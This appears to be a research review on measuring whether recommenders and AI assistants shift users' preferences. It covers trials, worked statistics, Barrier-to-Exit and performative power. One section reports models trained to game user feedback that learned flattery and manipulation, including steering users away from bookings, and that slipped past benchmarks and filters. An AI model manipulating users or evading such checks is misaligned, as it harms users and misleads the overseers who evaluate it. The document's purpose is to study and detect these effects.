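Suppose a reader clicks on more and more political articles over a year, and a news site gets better at predicting those clicks. The site may have learned a taste the reader always had. An election may have made the reader keener on politics, or the site may have done so by showing so much of it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, point out that these explanations are hard to tell apart when a system keeps learning from its users, because all three can produce the same clicks. They call this an observer effect, since the system often alters the preferences it is measuring.

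The test missing from the X experiment would help with this problem, which collecting more clicks does not solve. In that test, a saved copy of the recommender predicts the clicks of people who used the system and people who did not. Because the copy cannot learn and both groups live through the same election, a difference in how well it predicts their clicks would suggest that the system had changed its users.

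### Users who act with the algorithm in mind

Clicks can also change while the system and the user's taste stay the same. Someone may skip a song they enjoy so that the app won't play ten more like it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

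Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second group, and those given no information fell in between. The player chose songs at random regardless of what people did, so differences between the groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

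Half the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions had not mentioned, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they definitely changed their behavior like this in everyday life. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

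A recommender can become more accurate because users learn to send clearer signals, even if their preferences haven't changed. Someone looking only at the data could mistake this for drift. They could also miss real drift if users hide a new interest to avoid being flooded with related recommendations.

### Tests before release

Developers can check for drift before anyone uses a system. Krueger and colleagues' small tests check whether a training method leads a learner to exploit delayed influence. Such tests take few resources, but they do not show how strong the effect would be in a real product.

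Tests of finished models are more common. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for flattery and one for toxic language on the models they had trained to game feedback. They expected the benchmarks to catch the problem, because harmful habits learned in one setting often carried over to others. But the scores were often unchanged, even when every simulated user in training had rewarded manipulation. When only 2% of users had done so, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. Mixing safety data into training improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so the benchmarks would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

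Williams and colleagues think the benchmarks failed because their questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Even a test with realistic users could miss it, because a large effect on a few people barely changes the average. Suppose a test scores flattery from 0 to 100, and a model's score rises by 40 points with 2% of users and stays the same with everyone else. Its average rises by only 0.8 points. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25, comparing 1,000 answers from each version of the model gives a standard error of 1.1 points, so the rise would look like chance.

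Reading individual conversations is a better way to find rare behaviour. A random sample of 150 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one from the affected 2%. The reviewer must then recognise the problem, which Williams and colleagues' filter often failed to do when the assistant steered people away from bookings. The check also requires conversations like those used in training, and outsiders rarely have them.

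### Simulated users

A simulation can cover months of use in a few hours without exposing anyone to harm. To run one, a developer must either learn how users behave from past records or have a language model play the users. Simulations are most useful for comparing unreleased systems. But their errors can be large where they matter most. For example, Carroll and colleagues' learned model gave a recommender a positive score on natural preferences when its true score was negative.

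*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for studying chatbots' long-run effects, describes further problems with simulated conversations. Most cover only a few sessions, and they become less realistic as they get longer. The simulated people may be stereotypes, and their reactions cannot reveal a risk that is missing from the model's training data. A change in simulated users is therefore a reason to study real people but not evidence that they change.

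### A trial with a comparison group

The most direct way to find out whether an assistant changes people is to give it to some of them at random. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people, give a random half an assistant for six months and ask the other half to go without. At the start, 50% of each group would rather have help with type A tasks than type B. At the end, 58% of the group with the assistant would, compared with 53% of the group without it.

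Looking only at people with the assistant, preference for A appears to have risen by 8 points. But 3 of those points happened without the assistant, so the estimated effect is 5. Its standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, so the assistant probably changed preferences, but the effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. A trial of this size would detect a true effect of 5 points only about 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point, which could still matter in a product with many millions of users, the researchers would need nearly 39,000 people in each group.

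People who drop out can create a false effect. Suppose 100 people in the assistant group quit because it served them badly, and all of them preferred type B. If 522 of the remaining 900 prefer A, A's share is 58%. Among all 1,000 people, it is 52.2%, and the gap disappears. The researchers therefore also need to survey people who quit. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them.

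Random assignment shows only the effects of what researchers assign. Li and colleagues report that an updated version of Fang and colleagues' 28-day ChatGPT trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the outcomes it measured. Heavier use was still linked to worse outcomes, but the trial could not explain why because participants chose how long to talk.

The choice of comparison group matters too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 944 people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. Most of this gap came from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again, since about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had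 chosen an AI before the conversation. A third group that talked to nobody would have helped to separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of talking to a human.

### Whether people moved towards what the assistant does best

A difference between groups shows that the assistant influenced users, but to count as drift, the change must also be towards tasks that the assistant handles better. With only two types of task, any change has a roughly even chance of going in that direction, so the researchers can learn more by dividing the tasks into more types. Suppose they measure the assistant's success rate for each type on a fixed set of tasks before the trial, then find the following preferences at the end.

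| Task | Success rate | Preferred with the assistant | Preferred without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails (A) | 95% | 33% | 29% | +4 |
| Summarising documents (A) | 85% | 25% | 24% | +1 |
| Checking contracts (B) | 65% | 24% | 26% | −2 |
| Booking travel (B) | 55% | 18% | 21% | −3 |

Preferences moved most towards the tasks that the assistant does best. If people's requests matched these preferences, the assistant's overall success rate would be 78.1% for the group that had it and 76.4% for the group that didn't. The change in preferences would add 1.7 percentage points to the success rate without any improvement in the assistant.

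Drift would produce this pattern, but none of the four gaps is statistically significant by itself, and the order could be a coincidence. Or perhaps any chatbot makes people think of writing tasks. To check, the researchers could give another group an assistant that is good at contracts and travel but poor at emails. If each group moves towards what its own assistant does well, drift is a much better explanation.

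### Taking the assistant away

Drift is also supposed to last, so researchers need to check whether it persists after people stop using the system. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants handled the last dilemma without AI, which served as a withdrawal period of a few minutes. The withdrawal period would have to be much longer for an assistant that someone has used for six months.

Taking the system away from users to see what changes can be misleading without a comparison group that never used it, because the system's influence may last after people stop using it, as the results of Gauthier and colleagues on X suggest.

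In the illustrative trial, the researchers could take the assistant away from a third group after four months. A final preference for A near 53% in that group would mean the effect was temporary, while one near 58% would mean it had lasted at least two months. But if half the effect had faded, the group would end at 55.5%, and reliably distinguishing that from either 53% or 58% would take more than 6,000 people per group.

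People who lose the assistant may switch to a rival, which would keep the change going. The change can also persist in their surroundings, such as the accounts they follow, rather than in what they want.

### Asking people outside the product

Researchers can ask people what they want in a separate survey that the assistant neither sees nor learns from. This removes people's main reason to answer strategically. It also lets them express wants that usage records miss, since people can ask a product only for what it offers. The survey has to ask the same questions before and after people use the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked about AI chatbots in general and later about the particular chatbot each person had used, so they left the first answers out of part of their analysis.

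Whether people say they prefer an AI depends on how and when they are asked. When Shi and colleagues offered people a choice between an AI and a human stranger, between 63% and 76% chose the AI. In their 28-day study, where the question did not say who the human would be, more people preferred a human. People answered immediately after the five-minute conversations, so Shi and colleagues could not tell whether the preference would last. They also thought that some participants might have asked for the opposite of what they wanted because they had just been given a partner they did not choose.

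A survey can also measure whether people welcome the change, which their behaviour does not reveal. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so researchers have to ask about *meta-preferences*, the preferences people want to have. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but they accept that a system might change those too. It is therefore safer to ask before people start using the system, because someone whose meta-preferences have already changed may approve of changes they would once have rejected.

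### Barrier-to-Exit

Some measures use only records that already exist. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed *Barrier-to-Exit*, an estimate of how much effort people must make before a recommender recognises that their preferences have changed. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to book ratings on Amazon. A person's apparent preference for category i in period t is

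cₜⁱ = Σⱼ mₜⱼⁱ rₜⱼ

Here rₜⱼ is the rating the person gave to book j, and mₜⱼⁱ is how well that book fits the category, from 0 to 1. The upper and lower thresholds are the average of the person's recent values plus and minus two standard deviations. When their preference goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the values in between.

Suppose a reader's thresholds for thrillers stay at 8 and 2, though in practice they would move. If the reader's values are 9, 5, 4, 6 and 1, the barrier is the sum of the values between the thresholds, 5 + 4 + 6 = 15. If the values are 9, 5 and 1, the barrier is 5. A reader who drops straight from 9 to 1 gets no score, because there are no values in between to add.

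The Amazon data contained about 51 million ratings by about 15 million people between 1998 and 2018. Rystrøm kept only people with more than 20 ratings, and 50,626 of them had changed preferences by this definition. Their barriers rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades, after adjusting for how many books they rated.

Rystrøm concedes that the sample is biased. It consists mainly of very active reviewers, about one in 300 of the people in the data, so the result does not extend to Amazon's customers in general. Ratings are also a small part of what Amazon's recommender learns from, and purchases and browsing probably matter more. Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no conclusive evidence of manipulation.

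The sample also leaves out anyone whose tastes never cross both thresholds, because they get no score, so it misses the people a recommender has locked in most completely. The study has no comparison group to rule out other causes. Over 20 years, a wider choice of books or new rating habits could have raised the barrier even if the recommender had no effect.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a company could move its users if it chose to. They define performative power as

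P = max over f of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users, and z(u) is whatever the researcher wants to know about user u, such as the share of their requests that are type A. z_f(u) is what that figure would be if the company took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over all users, using the action that makes the average largest.

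For example, three users make 50%, 60% and 70% of their requests for type A, and some change to the assistant would move them to 60%, 60% and 64%. Regardless of direction, they would move by 10, 0 and 6 points, an average of 5.3. The group's average share would rise by only 1.3 points, because the third user's decrease would offset part of the first user's increase.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways to make predictions more accurate: *learning*, which fits the predictions to people as they are, and *steering*, which moves people towards behaviour that suits the predictions. They prove that a company with little performative power can gain little by steering. In their theoretical model, a company has more of this power when it can treat each user differently and less when it faces competition.

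An experiment usually has to compare group averages instead of measuring how much each user changes, and it tests only a few of the actions a company could take. For both reasons, its result is a minimum estimate of the company's power over its users. A large figure is therefore enough to establish that power, though the company may still have it when the figure is small.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power in web search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%.

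If people click the top result in 40% of searches, a 42% cut lowers that rate by about 17 percentage points, and Google's performative power over those clicks is at least that large. These are effects on single searches, though, and they do not show that anyone's preferences changed afterwards. To measure power over preferences, researchers could let z(u) be a person's answer to a survey some weeks after the action ended. The 5-point gap in the illustrative trial is one such estimate.

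### Checking assistants already in use

Companies own most of the long-run records of how people use assistants, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a large bottleneck for research. The controlled trials in their review mostly lasted three or four weeks, and the longest lasted twelve. Studies of everyday use cover far more people, but they cannot separate an assistant's influence from that of other events in people's lives. Some researchers now collect conversations that users donate, although these users may not be typical.

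Such records can reveal patterns that no single conversation contains. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious, but ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may signal growing risk. Programs can estimate people's moods or attitudes from what they write, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that these estimates are weak unless someone has checked them carefully. Such estimates would be especially doubtful as evidence of drift, because users who learn which phrasings work best will write differently even if their attitudes stay the same.

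Outsiders can also use "sock puppets", fake accounts that interact with a system in a controlled way. Rystrøm suggests them for recommender systems. To test an assistant, a researcher could give several accounts different histories and then make the same request from each one. This would show whether stored memory changes the assistant's advice, but it wouldn't test whether that advice affects real users.

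Rystrøm also considers leaving audits to the companies, which have the best data but may not report bad news accurately, so someone else would have to verify the results. Shi and colleagues' 28-day study was a compromise in which OpenAI gave researchers access to conversation data. A company could extend this by turning off memory for a small random group of users for a year and letting outside researchers survey them and a comparison group. Li and colleagues advise researchers to specify what would count as an adverse change and why. If they did so before seeing the results, neither they nor the company could redefine harm to fit the findings.
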